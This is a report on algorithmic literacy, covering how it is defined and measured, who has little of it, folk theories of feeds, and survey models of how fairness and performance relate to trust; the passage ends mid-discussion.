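# Algorithmic literacy: why users who know little about algorithms judge them by performance rather than fairness

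## What algorithmic literacy is, and what people can ask of an algorithm

Algorithmic literacy is knowing where algorithms are used, how they work, and how to question their output. Researchers borrowed the idea from media literacy, the ability to find, analyse, judge and produce media messages. Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024), in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, reviewed 169 works on algorithmic literacy and found that publications had increased sharply since 2018. One claim in this literature is that people who know little about algorithms judge them by whether they work, seldom ask whether they are fair, and assume the output is right.

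A woman opens the video app TikTok, and an algorithm chooses the first clip on her "For You" page. Later she applies for a loan on her bank's website and enters her income, rent and debts. A minute later, another algorithm rejects her application. She could ask much the same questions about both algorithms. She could ask how well they work, which depends on whether TikTok's clips are good and whether the bank's software correctly predicts who will repay. She could also ask whether each algorithm is fair to her and to people unlike her, who is responsible when it goes wrong, whether she can see how it works, and whether anyone can explain why it produced this clip or this refusal rather than a different result.

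An algorithm is a procedure, usually run by software, that turns data into an output such as a ranking, a recommendation, a decision or a text. According to *Making Sense of Algorithm* (Felaco, 2025), the data for the video feed include her likes, views and replies, the accounts she follows, and her phone's language and location settings. The output is the order in which clips appear. For the loan, the data are her finances and the output is a yes or a no. She also influences the feed as she uses it, because each clip she watches to the end alters what comes next, whereas she fills in the bank's form only once. *Algorithm-Literacy as a Subset of Media and Information Literacy* (2024) lists four things that everyday algorithms do with content: rank it, recommend it, predict it (as when a search box completes a phrase) and, since the arrival of chatbots, generate it.

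### Awareness, knowledge, feelings and behaviour

Dogruel (2021), in *What is Algorithm Literacy?*, put together a definition from older work on media, digital and privacy literacy. It has four parts:

- Awareness and knowledge. A user is aware if she can tell that a service sorts, ranks or filters by algorithm. She has knowledge if she understands in general what kinds of algorithm there are, what they do and what data they draw on.
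- Critical evaluation, the ability to weigh the benefits and risks of algorithms for oneself and for society.
- Coping, which covers such things as browsing privately, checking a second search engine, or complaining about a platform in public.
- Creation and design, the ability to modify algorithms or write them.

Dogruel also drew on interviews of about an hour with German internet users aged 17 to 70, which show that one person can know much more about some uses of algorithms than others. Most interviewees knew that the advertisements they saw were based on their browsing. A 70-year-old man described seeing advertisements for a Spanish red wine a day after he had taken an interest in it. The same interviewees were less familiar with the algorithms that sorted their news or those in navigation services. Some had come across the word "algorithm" but could not say what it meant.

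The four parts build on one another. Someone who does not know that an algorithm is at work is unlikely to evaluate its consequences, and even less likely to act on them. Knowledge is therefore a precondition for action, but it does not necessarily lead to it. *When knowing more means doing less* reports a May 2025 survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who knew more about feed algorithms thought social media content less reliable, yet they were also less inclined to correct misinformation (a modest correlation of −0.23). The suggested explanation is "algorithmic cynicism", a sense that one person's efforts change nothing, but the survey did not measure cynicism. Because people were surveyed only once, the results also cannot show what caused what.

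Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum (2023), in *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?*, instead divide algorithmic literacy into cognitive and behavioural dimensions and add an affective one. When Gagrčin and colleagues sorted their 169 works by this scheme, 117 dealt with what users know or believe, 79 with what they feel and 40 with what they do (some works counted more than once). The feelings ranged from appreciation through unease and aversion to resignation. Some users adapted the system to their own ends, some went along with it, some gamed it and some avoided it.

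The affective dimension makes the claim about low literacy harder to test. Gagrčin and colleagues, following Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum, include users' views on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithms in this dimension, and therefore in literacy. A library science definition quoted in *Algorithm-Literacy as a Subset of Media and Information Literacy* also makes understanding ethical issues part of literacy. Under definitions like these, literate people care more about fairness partly because caring about it helps them qualify as literate. A test needs a narrower definition, so this report uses "algorithmic literacy" to mean awareness that algorithms are in use, knowledge of how they work, and the ability to evaluate and respond to their output. This definition treats judging whether a system is fair as a skill and leaves open whether a person uses it.

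Researchers measure algorithmic literacy either by scoring people's answers to test questions (tested literacy) or by asking people to rate their own knowledge (self-rated literacy). AI literacy is the same idea applied to artificial intelligence, and has a separate name mainly because researchers measure it with different tests.

### Three reasons why a box stays closed

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose workings she cannot see or does not understand. Dogruel draws on researcher Jenna Burrell's work to give several reasons why an algorithm may be a black box, and these reasons call for different remedies.

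Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. Platforms treat their ranking rules as business secrets, and a bank may not want rivals to copy its scoring formula or applicants to learn how to get round it. However much the woman who was refused a loan knows about algorithms in general, she cannot read the bank's formula unless the bank discloses it.

Complexity can make an algorithm a black box even when nobody is hiding how it works. Its behavior depends on the data it processes, so reading the code is not enough to predict what it will do. Dogruel considers it almost impossible, even for experts, to understand such systems completely. A simplified account of the system might help, or a method for working out which inputs mattered in a given case.

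An algorithm can also be opaque because the user lacks knowledge, which teaching can remedy. Suppose the bank's software adds up points for ten facts about each applicant, and the bank prints the whole points table in a leaflet. Nothing in the table is secret and little of it is complicated, but the software is still opaque to a customer who does not know that a points table exists or how to read one.

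So literacy deals with only one of the three. A well-informed TikTok user knows that the platform ranks clips by secret rules, but she does not know the rules. Researchers often don't know them either. Gagrčin and colleagues point out that the code is proprietary, keeps changing and differs from platform to platform, so even specialists cannot say for certain what a particular feed is doing. Researchers who test users' knowledge therefore keep to undisputed facts, such as that Facebook personalises its news feed. In their research agenda, Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum ask how to balance the literacy expected of users against the transparency developers owe them. This question also matters for the claim about low literacy, because a customer who never asks whether a bank's software is fair may know too little to ask, or the bank may have given her no information to judge it by.

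### Performance, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability

The five questions about the feed and the loan each have a term in the literature.

Performance is how well a system does its task as the user sees it. It takes in accuracy, relevance, speed and personal fit.

Fairness is whether a system treats people and groups justly, in its procedure or in its results. The two can differ, since a bank may apply one rule to every applicant and still refuse people from one neighbourhood far more often than people from another. Felaco gave 50 young Italian TikTok users two short stories that show how much fairness differs from performance. In one, which is about performance, Enrica finds her feed dull at first, but it comes to match her interests and TikTok becomes her favourite app. In the other, which is at least partly about fairness, Andrea makes good videos on LGBTQ+ subjects,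 keeps to the platform's rules, and gets hardly any views. A viewer like Enrica could be entirely happy with her feed while videos like Andrea's went mostly unseen.

Accountability means that someone can be held responsible for a system's output and made to correct it. In the loan example, this person might be a named employee who can reverse the refusal.

Transparency and explainability are different but easy to confuse. A system is transparent if its use, data and rules are open to view, and explainable if someone can give the reasons for an output in terms a person understands. A bank that publishes four hundred pages of documentation is transparent, but an applicant may still not understand why she was refused a loan. If the bank tells her "your debts are too high for your income", and that is the true reason, it has explained the refusal even if it keeps its formula secret.

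### What trust in a machine rests on

Researchers studying industrial automation asked similar questions earlier. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, deals with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and paper mills. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and could be harmed. Trust guides people's decisions when full understanding is impractical, as when an operator who cannot follow everything a machine does has to decide whether to leave it running.

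Lee and See name three grounds for trusting automation. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable, predictable and capable it has been. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is used as they intended. Lee and See liken these to ability, integrity and goodwill as grounds for trusting a person.

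Performance in the everyday sense fits the first ground directly. Transparency and explainability belong to process, since both concern how a system works. Fairness is a matter of process when the question is whether a procedure is even-handed, and of purpose when the question is whether a system serves its users, its owner or one group at the expense of another. Accountability fits least well, because it concerns the people responsible for the system. It is closest to purpose, where Lee and See place "fiduciary responsibility", the duty to look after someone else's interests.

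The scheme needs some adjustment for feeds and loans. Lee and See wrote about operators, whose goals are roughly the ones the machine was built for. A pilot and an autopilot designer, for example, both want the aircraft to arrive. A video platform wants its users to keep watching, which may not be what they want for themselves. A loan applicant is even further from the pilot's position, because the operator is the bank. Software that predicts defaults accurately performs well for the bank, but its average accuracy does not help an applicant whom it wrongly refuses. She therefore has more reason than the pilot to ask whom the software serves.

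For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex inhabited mainly by retirees. Each had to decide whether an institution should adopt a system, either software that predicts a jobseeker's chances of employment or a health-monitoring wristband for elderly care, and could question a researcher about it first. Participants who saw high risks asked what the institution intended by using the system, while those who saw low risks asked how the system operated. This is some evidence against the idea that people without technical knowledge look only at performance, but these participants had been given the task of asking questions, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

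People may also infer one ground for trust from another. Lee and See note that someone who has seen a system perform well may infer that its inner workings are sound, and then infer from those workings what its designers meant it to do. A person who knows nothing about the system's process or purpose can therefore come to trust it on all three grounds with evidence only of its performance. Lee and See consider such trust fragile, more so than trust based on an understanding of motives.

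Researchers still use the three grounds for newer systems. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) applies them to AI agents, which are programs that send emails or change files on a user's behalf. It also considers whether the agent should have acted at all, a question that doesn't arise with the feed or the loan.

Trust is different from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, and the loan applicant may distrust the bank's software but still be subject to its decision. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do. It can lead to over-reliance, which means acting on output that is wrong. Their example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

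### The claim in four parts

The claim about low literacy owes much to surveys of people who use recommendation services, such as the comparison of streaming users by Shin, Rasul and Fotiadis (2021), in *Why am I seeing this?* It tends to come as a single statement, but it contains four propositions:

1. People with low algorithmic literacy weigh performance more heavily than anything else when they judge an algorithm.
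2. They give little weight to fairness.
3. They assume that the output is right.
4. They do these things because they lack knowledge.

The evidence for each of the four propositions is different. A person can put accuracy first and still refuse to use a system she thinks is unfair, or ignore fairness and still doubt every recommendation she gets. Even if the first three propositions are all true of her, the reason may be lack of time or a company's secrecy rather than something she failed to learn.

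## How algorithmic literacy is measured and who has little of it

All four propositions are about people with low algorithmic literacy, so testing the propositions requires identifying such people first. Researchers ask people whether they are aware of algorithms, have them rate their own awareness on a scale, test their knowledge, or interview them. A person can count as literate by one method but not by another.

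### Questions and rating scales

The quickest method is to ask people directly. Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021), in *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Awareness of algorithms"), asked Norwegians how aware they were that algorithms present recommendations, advertisements and other content on the internet, with answers ranging from "no awareness" to "very high awareness". A question like this fits easily into a national survey, but respondents need to know the word "algorithm". Someone who has noticed that YouTube offers her gardening videos after she watches one may not know the word, and so may answer that she has no awareness. Gran and colleagues knew of this risk but used the word because they also wanted to find out how many people knew it. They add that such answers can reflect self-confidence as much as knowledge.

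A rating scale uses many items instead of a single question. Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese developed one in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021) and tested it for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. It has 13 statements about a named platform, and respondents rate how aware they are of each, from 1 ("not at all aware") to 5 ("completely aware"). The statements cover four subjects: that algorithms filter content, that they do so without human judgement, that users' own behaviour affects the results, and that the results can raise ethical problems. In one of the sample items in *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness Scale*, by Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş (2024), respondents rate how aware they are that the recommendations they get from algorithms depend on data about their online behaviour.

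When Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş gave a Turkish translation of the scale to 414 university students, its reliability (how well the answers to different statements agree with one another) was 0.90 out of a possible 1. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since a student may overrate herself on every statement. The sample statements are also all meant to be true, so respondents never have to tell true statements from false ones, and they may learn a fact from the statement they are rating.

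Three of the 13 statements are about ethics, including one that recommendations "can be subjected to human biases such as prejudices and stereotypes". Awareness of unfairness therefore counts toward literacy, as it does in the broader definitions.

### Tests with right and wrong answers

The think tank interface considers self-reports an unreliable measure of literacy, so in autumn 2020 it used questions and tasks to test 4,191 German internet users on digital news.

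Dogruel, Masur and Joeckel built a test of algorithmic literacy and tried out items on 331 people and then on 1,041. The final version has 22 yes-or-no items, 11 on where algorithms are used and 11 on how they work, and is scored by the number of correct answers. Tests of AI literacy, such as a 25-item one by Tully and colleagues, also score answers as right or wrong. In a typical item from a questionnaire by IWM Tübingen, a German research institute, respondents have to say whether it is true that "Content created by AI must be legally marked as such." The scoring key counts "false" as correct, but a new labelling law could make the key wrong. Any test in a field that changes quickly has this weakness.

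Another weakness is that someone who knows nothing will get about 11 of 22 yes-or-no items right by guessing. In *Algorithmic literacy in medical students*, Kampa (2021) reduced this problem by giving German medical students a test on which a guess had only a 25% chance of being right. After each question, the students also marked "I don't know", "I suppose" or "I'm sure". With these ratings, a researcher can distinguish a student who has no idea how an algorithm controls an insulin pump from one who is sure of something false. This matters for the claim about low literacy because someone who is aware of her ignorance may be more cautious than someone who is confidently mistaken.

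It is also unclear whether correct true-or-false answers show understanding, knowledge, awareness or something else, a question Taylor and co-authors raise about surveys on the uses of personal data. Someone who heard on the radio that news feeds are personalised could answer correctly and still assume that the top story on their own phone is the most important news of the day. Dogruel's test covers only awareness and knowledge, and Dogruel lists measuring what people do about algorithms as future work.

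### How a high rating and a low score can coexist

Karin, a hypothetical 58-year-old bookkeeper, watches YouTube every evening. A researcher gives her the 13 statements, with "YouTube" filled in as the platform. She has often noticed that her recommendations follow what she watches, and the other statements also sound familiar. She gives nine statements a 5 and four a 4, for an average of 4.7.

The researcher then gives her a 22-item test covering many kinds of service. Karin answers that two people who type the same words into a search engine always get the same results, that a navigation app detects traffic jams from its maps alone, and that editors arrange every story on a personalised news site by hand. She gets 12 items right, one more than she would get on average by guessing.

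Karin was honest both times. On the scale she was recognising statements about an app she knows well, but in the test she had to decide for herself about services she had never thought about. The people Dogruel interviewed for earlier work also knew much more about some uses of algorithms than others, in their case more about advertisements than about news or navigation. A software engineer might show the opposite pattern, rating herself 3 on most statements because she knows how much of YouTube's system is secret, and then getting 21 of the 22 test items right. A researcher with only the ratings would put Karin in the high-literacy group and the engineer below her.

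### Interviews and invented situations

Interviews let people explain what they think in their own words, and they are the most common method in this field. Gagrčin and colleagues counted 42 interview studies, 25 surveys and 10 survey experiments among the 169 works they reviewed.

Felaco used a method close to an interview, asking open-ended questions about short stories and deliberately avoiding the word "algorithm". In one story, Chiara is new to TikTok, sees clips that don't interest her and doesn't know how to get different ones. Participants said whether anything similar had happened to them and what Chiara could do. Someone who advised her to watch the clips she likes to the end and swipe past the rest would show a working knowledge of the feed, even if they would have answered "no awareness" in the Norwegian survey. *Survey Questionnaires and the Measurement of Algorithmic Awareness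 in Social Research*, a conference abstract from the University of Naples, recommends using situations like this in surveys too, because people find it hard to judge their awareness of something so abstract.

Open answers take a long time to collect and interpret, so samples are small and don't show how common a belief is. Felaco's 50 participants all used TikTok and had volunteered in response to a post on a research assistant's account, so they were unlikely to include the people who know least. Interviews can also underestimate what people know if they are bad at explaining it. Gagrčin and colleagues note that many young people adapt to a platform using intuitions they cannot put into words.

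### Who knows least

Gran and colleagues surveyed 1,558 Norwegians in late 2016 and 1,624 in late 2018, and weighted the answers to match the population. In 2016, 58% reported no awareness of algorithms. In 2018, 41% reported none and another 21% reported low awareness. The survey data don't explain this large fall in the share with no awareness, but Gran and colleagues suggest that heavier use of social media and streaming may have contributed, along with news in 2018 about the EU's data protection law and the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

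Age made the biggest difference. In 2018, 60% of people aged 50 or over reported no awareness of algorithms, compared with 26% of those aged 30 to 49 and 27% of those aged 15 to 29. Among people without higher education, 46% reported no awareness, compared with 24% of those with a long university education. More women (48%) than men (34%) reported no awareness, and this gap had grown since 2016.

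Gran and colleagues then divided the 2018 respondents into six groups. They put everyone who reported no awareness into one group and used a statistical program to sort the rest into five, based on their reported awareness, their attitudes to algorithms, and their age, gender, education and place of residence.

| Group | Share | Average age | Reported awareness | Attitude to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
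| Unaware | 41% | 53 | None | No data |
| Uncertain | 12% | 41 | Mostly low | Neutral, or positive about recommendations |
| Affirmative | 12% | 34 | Low to high | Mostly positive |
| Neutral | 11% | 39 | Some | Neutral |
| Sceptical | 14% | 45 | Low or some | Mostly negative, with many "don't know" answers |
| Critical | 10% | 39 | High or very high | Mostly negative |

The critical group fits the claim about literacy. Its members say they know a lot about algorithms, and 88% of them dislike algorithmic advertising, 78% dislike algorithms choosing the content of their feeds, and 60% dislike recommendations on services such as YouTube. But 28% of the affirmative group, which mostly approves of algorithms, also reported high awareness. The sceptical group disapproves without claiming to know much. *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (Grant, 2021), a summary of an English-language paper on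 the same survey, reports that people with more awareness had more definite opinions of recommendations, both for and against. People with little awareness were more often neutral or answered "I don't know".

Having no opinion of an algorithm is different from believing that its output is right. The survey cannot show what the unaware 41% believed, although they matter most to the claim, because Gran and colleagues put the attitude questions only to people who reported some awareness.

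Americans' knowledge of search engines also varied with education. *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (Cotter and Reisdorf, 2020) used a January 2017 survey of 2,018 internet users. Respondents rated the influence of six factors on search results from 1 (none) to 4 (strong). The factors were a site's popularity, its relevance to the search terms, how well it had optimised its visibility, fees paid to the search engine, and the user's location and past searches. Cotter and Reisdorf treated all six as real influences, so they counted higher ratings as more knowledge.

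More educated people scored slightly higher and older people slightly lower, while income, gender and race made no significant difference. All these factors and people's ratings of their own search ability together accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores. The self-ratings had the strongest link with scores, about twice as strong as education's.

The range of purposes for which people used search engines mattered much more. Cotter and Reisdorf asked about eight purposes, such as checking the news, finding entertainment and going quickly to a known website. When they added this breadth of use to the analysis, they could account for 27% of the variation in scores, and breadth had nearly five times the effect of education. Once they had allowed for breadth, neither age nor how often people searched made a further difference. The result for age suggests that older people scored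 lower partly because they used search engines for fewer things. Cotter and Reisdorf conclude that people learn about algorithms largely through varied use, although education and income also affect how widely they use search engines.

The six-factor measure may exaggerate this result because it contains no false factors, so anyone who answers "strong influence" six times gets the highest score. Some people choose high numbers on any questionnaire, and they would look like both broad users and knowledgeable ones. Cotter and Reisdorf acknowledge that the survey was not designed to measure algorithmic knowledge and that they used the questions that came closest.

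The evidence on gender is less settled than summaries suggest. Felaco and Gagrčin and colleagues both cite Cotter and Reisdorf for the finding that men know more about algorithms, but Cotter and Reisdorf found no gender difference. The Norwegian gap is in self-reported awareness, and Gran and colleagues say that men may just be more willing to claim knowledge. However, Gagrčin and colleagues also cite *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context* (Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese, 2021) for the finding that men, younger people and more educated people are less likely to hold false beliefs about algorithms. Women may know less on average, claim less knowledge, or both.

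In *Being aware of algorithmic personalization?*, Eder and Sehl surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom in January 2021. Awareness that algorithms personalise news differed again by age and gender, and also by political interest and platform.

All of these surveys took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the Norwegian 41% should be read as a 2018 figure. Awareness has probably risen since. Gagrčin and colleagues found that researchers generally think it has, but that studies following the same people over time are lacking.

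Chung (2024) compares algorithmic knowledge to civic and economic knowledge, which are also unevenly spread, and warns that people who have little of it may accept false or biased output without question. This warning is close to the third proposition. Surveys of awareness can show how many people might be at risk, but not whether those people believe what algorithms show them.

### Folk theories

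People who score badly on a test may still have ideas about how an algorithm works, which researchers call folk theories. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) describes them as informal explanations of how a platform works that people use to decide what to do on it. People form these theories from their own use of the platform and from outside sources such as the news. The theories can be incomplete or wrong, and one person's theories can contradict each other.

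In 2015, Eslami and colleagues brought 40 Facebook users into a laboratory and used a specially built application to explore what they knew about their news feeds. According to Gran and colleagues, 62.5% of the participants had no idea that an algorithm was choosing the posts they saw. One participant had thought a friend's posts were missing because of the friendship: "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]". The study takes its title from this remark.

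DeVito gives the hypothetical example of a woman whose family does not know that she is queer. She needs Facebook both for support from the local queer community and for contact with her family, and she believes that it sends posts to people who seem interested in similar things. So she fills her queer posts with tags and keywords that would not match her family's interests. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something. The example shows why it is hard to call a folk theory right or wrong, since hers was good enough to act on until the platform changed. To see how people notice such changes and adapt to them, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users through seven weeks of prompts and interviews.

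Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such ideas. Eslami and colleagues concluded that awareness of algorithms was low. DeVito and colleagues argued in earlier work that studies underestimate awareness because they overlook vague or abstract understanding. How much such ideas matter depends partly on what awareness is for. A rough idea that "Facebook decides what I see" may be enough to make someone suspicious of her feed, but not to help her change it.

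Recent work with older YouTube users supports DeVito's side. In two studies reported in *When YouTube Meets Grandma* (2025), Zhang and Liu asked people aged 60 to 75 to draw how they thought YouTube chose videos for them. Some compared YouTube to a free newspaper, in which advertisements pay for the stories, or to television, where commercials are chosen to suit the likely viewers. Others relied on their experience with different apps, assuming, for example, that YouTube listened to conversations about refrigerators because Facebook seemed to.

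Most participants nevertheless knew that algorithms chose their videos, and could name some of the data involved, such as their searches, subscriptions and viewing. Some thought YouTube looked for videos similar to ones they had clicked on, while others thought it inferred their tastes from their age, gender or location. Several acted on these beliefs by clicking on some videos and ignoring others to "train" the system, clearing their history to start again, or watching without logging in.

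These participants were in the age range where Norwegians had most often reported no awareness of algorithms. The two results are compatible because Zhang and Liu's study came several years later and looked at people who already used YouTube. Their findings are a reason not to assume that an older person with a low score is a passive viewer with no ideas about the system.

A mistaken folk theory can lead people to change the wrong behavior. Someone who thinks YouTube listens through her phone might stop talking about refrigerators near it but keep watching refrigerator reviews, and her recommendations would stay the same. Gagrčin and colleagues warn that people who learn only from their own use may keep adapting to impressions nobody has checked.

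Folk theories can also be about fairness. Gagrčin and colleagues cite several studies of TikTok users who believe that the "For You" algorithm suppresses content connected with race, body size, disability, class or LGBTQ+ identity. These users, or people like them, had posted videos that few people saw, and they concluded that the platform was treating them unfairly. They were not applying technical knowledge of the algorithm, which TikTok keeps secret. These studies count against the second proposition, that people with low literacy give little weight to fairness, although they did not test how much the users knew or compare them with other groups.

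### Why "low-literacy user" means different people

Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum say the field uses very diverse theories and measures. Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed 117 works that dealt with what users know or believe. Of these, 102 looked at users' own ideas about algorithms, and only 15 compared those ideas with established facts.

Definitions also vary. DeVito defines algorithmic literacy as the capacity and opportunity to be aware of algorithms and to use them strategically for one's own goals. By that definition, the woman with the tags was highly literate while her method worked. She became less literate when Facebook changed, even though she had forgotten nothing and her score on Dogruel's test would have stayed the same.

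In the Norwegian survey, a "low-literacy user" is someone who says she has not heard of algorithms. In the American study, it is someone who gives low ratings to six influences on search results. On Dogruel's test, it is someone who gets few items right, and on the 13-statement scale, someone who rates herself modestly. Karin is in the low-literacy group on the test but not on the scale, and the reverse could be true of the cautious engineer.

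Gagrčin and colleagues call for standard measures and a minimum set of facts that every user should know. Users would then add to this knowledge through experience with particular platforms. They compare this to driving, where everyone learns the same traffic rules and then gains skill through practice. Without a shared minimum, two studies can reach opposite conclusions about "low-literacy users" and both be right about the people they studied.

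The choice of measure matters most for the fourth proposition, that people judge algorithms as they do because they lack knowledge. A finding that people with low self-ratings care less about fairness may only describe people with little confidence. A researcher would have to test what people know to draw conclusions about those with little knowledge.

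## The survey models that link literacy, fairness and trust

Donghee Shin, a communication researcher, has produced much of the research that connects literacy with fairness and trust. Shin and various co-authors have studied news chatbots, algorithm-driven news and over-the-top (OTT) platforms such as Netflix, which deliver video over the internet. The researchers often ask people how fair, open and accurate a service seems and how much they trust it, then use a statistical model to estimate how the answers are related. The strength of the evidence that people with low literacy put performance ahead of fairness depends partly on what such a model can show.

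### Fairness as a sign of trustworthiness

Shin and Park (2019), in *Role of fairness, accountability, and transparency in algorithmic affordance*, combined surveys with interpretive methods, which explore how people make sense of things. They concluded that fairness, accountability and transparency have a "heuristic role", or serve as mental shortcuts, because of their links to trust. For example, someone who cannot inspect a news app's ranking rules may still have the impression that the app is even-handed, and may take that as a sign that she can trust it. Shin and Park did not settle where such impressions come from, and they listed how people actually perceive these three qualities as a subject for further study.

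A year later, Shin, Zhong and Biocca (2020), in *Beyond user experience*, made fairness and transparency part of a larger "Algorithm Acceptance Model". In this model, people's experience of an algorithm affects how satisfied they are with a service and whether they accept it. That experience includes ordinary design concerns, such as ease of use, and whether the service seems fair and open. Here too, fairness and transparency worked as shortcuts connected with trust.

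Both results describe users in general, and they fit poorly with the second proposition, that people with low literacy give little weight to fairness. Most people in the 2018 Norwegian survey reported little or no awareness of algorithms. If other populations are similar, many of the users who connect fairness with trust probably know little about algorithms. A well-informed minority could instead account for the whole connection, but researchers can only test this by comparing people with different levels of literacy.

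### Quick cues and careful thought

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken set out the theory behind these shortcuts in 1980, in her research on persuasion. According to the theory, people judge a message in two ways. In heuristic processing, they rely on quick cues, such as how expert the speaker seems. In systematic processing, they weigh the evidence and arguments. Systematic processing takes effort, so people tend to save it for judgements that matter to them and that they feel able to make. They can also use both at once.

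Suppose Netflix recommends a documentary to Karin, the hypothetical bookkeeper. She might accept the recommendation based on a quick cue, such as Netflix's familiar name, the quality of the last three films it suggested, or the machine heuristic, which is the assumption that whatever a machine produces is objective and accurate. She could instead look up reviews, think about what Netflix knows about her, and consider whether Netflix is promoting the film because it paid for it. That would be systematic processing, and it would take longer than most people want to spend choosing a film.

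The claim about low literacy suggests a simple role for literacy in this theory. Literate people would know enough to think systematically and notice unfairness, while everyone else would judge algorithms by whether their recommendations are good.

The roles are different in Shin's studies. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Shin, Zaid and Ibahrine, 2020) reports an online experiment on personalised algorithms in which both heuristic and systematic processing were linked to trust. Systematic processing was also linked to performance expectancy, the belief that a service will do its job well. Fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability had heuristic roles. This account is nearly the reverse of the simple version, because a general impression of fairness can be the quick cue, while careful thought goes with expectations about performance.

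*Why am I seeing this?* also attributes "heuristic functions" to literacy itself. Shin, Rasul and Fotiadis found that heuristic processes using literacy strongly affected how credible people found recommendations on OTT platforms, and how they understood the accuracy and personalisation of the results. People can use knowledge to make quick judgements, as experts in many fields do. For example, a viewer who knows that a streaming service draws on her viewing history can trust the label "Because you watched" as a cue and decide at once, without investigating, that the films below it are probably relevant.

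If literacy works like this, teaching people about algorithms won't necessarily make them examine each result more closely. Knowing where recommendations come from may lead some people to accept them faster and others to reject them faster.

### From questionnaire answers to path coefficients

Researchers often test accounts like these with structural equation models, which use questionnaire answers to estimate people's opinions and how strongly those opinions are related.

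*Role of Algorithm Awareness in Privacy Decision-Making Process*, a study of people's willingness to disclose personal information, uses a questionnaire with three statements about fairness, one of which is that an algorithmic platform does not discriminate or show favouritism. The software treats what a person's answers to these statements have in common as her opinion of the platform's fairness. It treats anything else in an answer as error, perhaps caused by misreading a word.

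The researcher then draws arrows between the opinions, for example from fairness to trust and from performance to trust. For each arrow, the software estimates a number called a path coefficient. Suppose the coefficient from fairness to trust is 0.4. If two people rate the service the same on performance but differ by one point on fairness, the one who rates it fairer will on average trust it 0.4 points more. Arrows can also form a chain, such as from fairness to trust to satisfaction. If each extra point of trust goes with 0.5 points more satisfaction, an extra point of fairness goes with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points more satisfaction through trust.

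In an invented example, a researcher asks users of a streaming service to rate its fairness, its performance and their trust in it from 1 to 7. She divides them into two groups by literacy and estimates an equation for each, leaving out a constant that does not affect the comparison.

| | High-literacy group | Low-literacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | trust = 0.4 fairness + 0.2 performance | trust = 0.1 fairness + 0.5 performance |
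| Change in trust if fairness falls by one point | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Change in trust if performance falls by one point | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Rise in performance that makes up for a one-point fall in fairness | 2 points | 0.2 points |

Suppose a newspaper reports that the service hides films by directors from certain countries, and everyone's fairness rating falls by one point while their performance ratings stay the same. Trust falls by 0.4 points in the high-literacy group and by only 0.1 in the low-literacy group. Slightly better recommendations could win back the low-literacy group's trust, but the high-literacy group would need a very large improvement. People in the low-literacy group still care a little about fairness, since their coefficient is above zero. This reading assumes that fairness ratings affect trust, which the equations alone cannot establish.

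The invented numbers show exactly the pattern that the claim about low literacy predicts. But coefficients from two groups will always differ somewhat by chance, so researchers need a way to tell whether a difference is real. *Why am I seeing this?* used a method called multiple-group comparison, which usually goes as follows:

1. The researcher checks that the questions work the same way in both groups. If one group takes "fair" to mean "unbiased" and the other takes it to mean "good value for money", she cannot sensibly compare their coefficients. A warning sign is that the answers to the fairness questions fit together differently in the two groups.
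2. She fits the model to both groups and lets the coefficient from fairness to trust differ between them.
3. She fits it again, but forces that coefficient to be the same in both groups.
4. If the model now fits the data much worse, the groups probably do differ.

The last two steps are needed because a coefficient can be statistically significant in one group but not in the other even when the groups don't differ. Suppose each of the invented fairness coefficients has a standard error of 0.15, meaning that it would typically vary by about that much from one sample to another. Then 0.4 is clearly above zero and 0.1 is not. But the gap of 0.3 between them has a standard error of about 0.21, and a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in six even if the groups were the same.

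### Whether the contrast is a finding

Showing that people with low literacy judge by performance and others by fairness would require separate coefficients for fairness and performance in each group, and a test of the differences. Of Shin's studies, *Why am I seeing this?* comes closest, because it compared two groups of streaming users. Its abstract reports findings on trust, credibility, and how people understand accuracy and personalisation, but does not report that less literate users gave more weight to performance or less weight to fairness.

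It does report a connection between literacy and performance, since accuracy and personalisation are both part of how well a recommendation system works. This connection fits the claim, because literate users may understand accuracy better and also care more about fairness, but it fits equally well with literate users being the ones who pay most attention to accuracy.

The contrast between two types of user is therefore better read as a plausible interpretation of a difference between groups than as a measurement of what each group cares about. People with only a rough idea of how a platform works cannot say much about its procedures, so they may judge it by what they can see for themselves, which is whether its recommendations are good.

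### What the ratings leave open

Even if a survey produced exactly the invented coefficients, there would be several possible explanations. For example, people in the low-literacy group may care about fairness as much as anyone but not know how fair the service is, so they guess when they rate its fairness on a questionnaire.

Suppose fairness has the same true weight of 0.4 in both groups, but in the low-literacy group only a quarter of the variation in fairness ratings reflects what people really think, and the rest is guesswork. If the guesses are unrelated to trust or performance, the estimated coefficient shrinks to 0.1, a quarter of its true value. This matches the number in the table, even though both groups care equally about fairness in this example.

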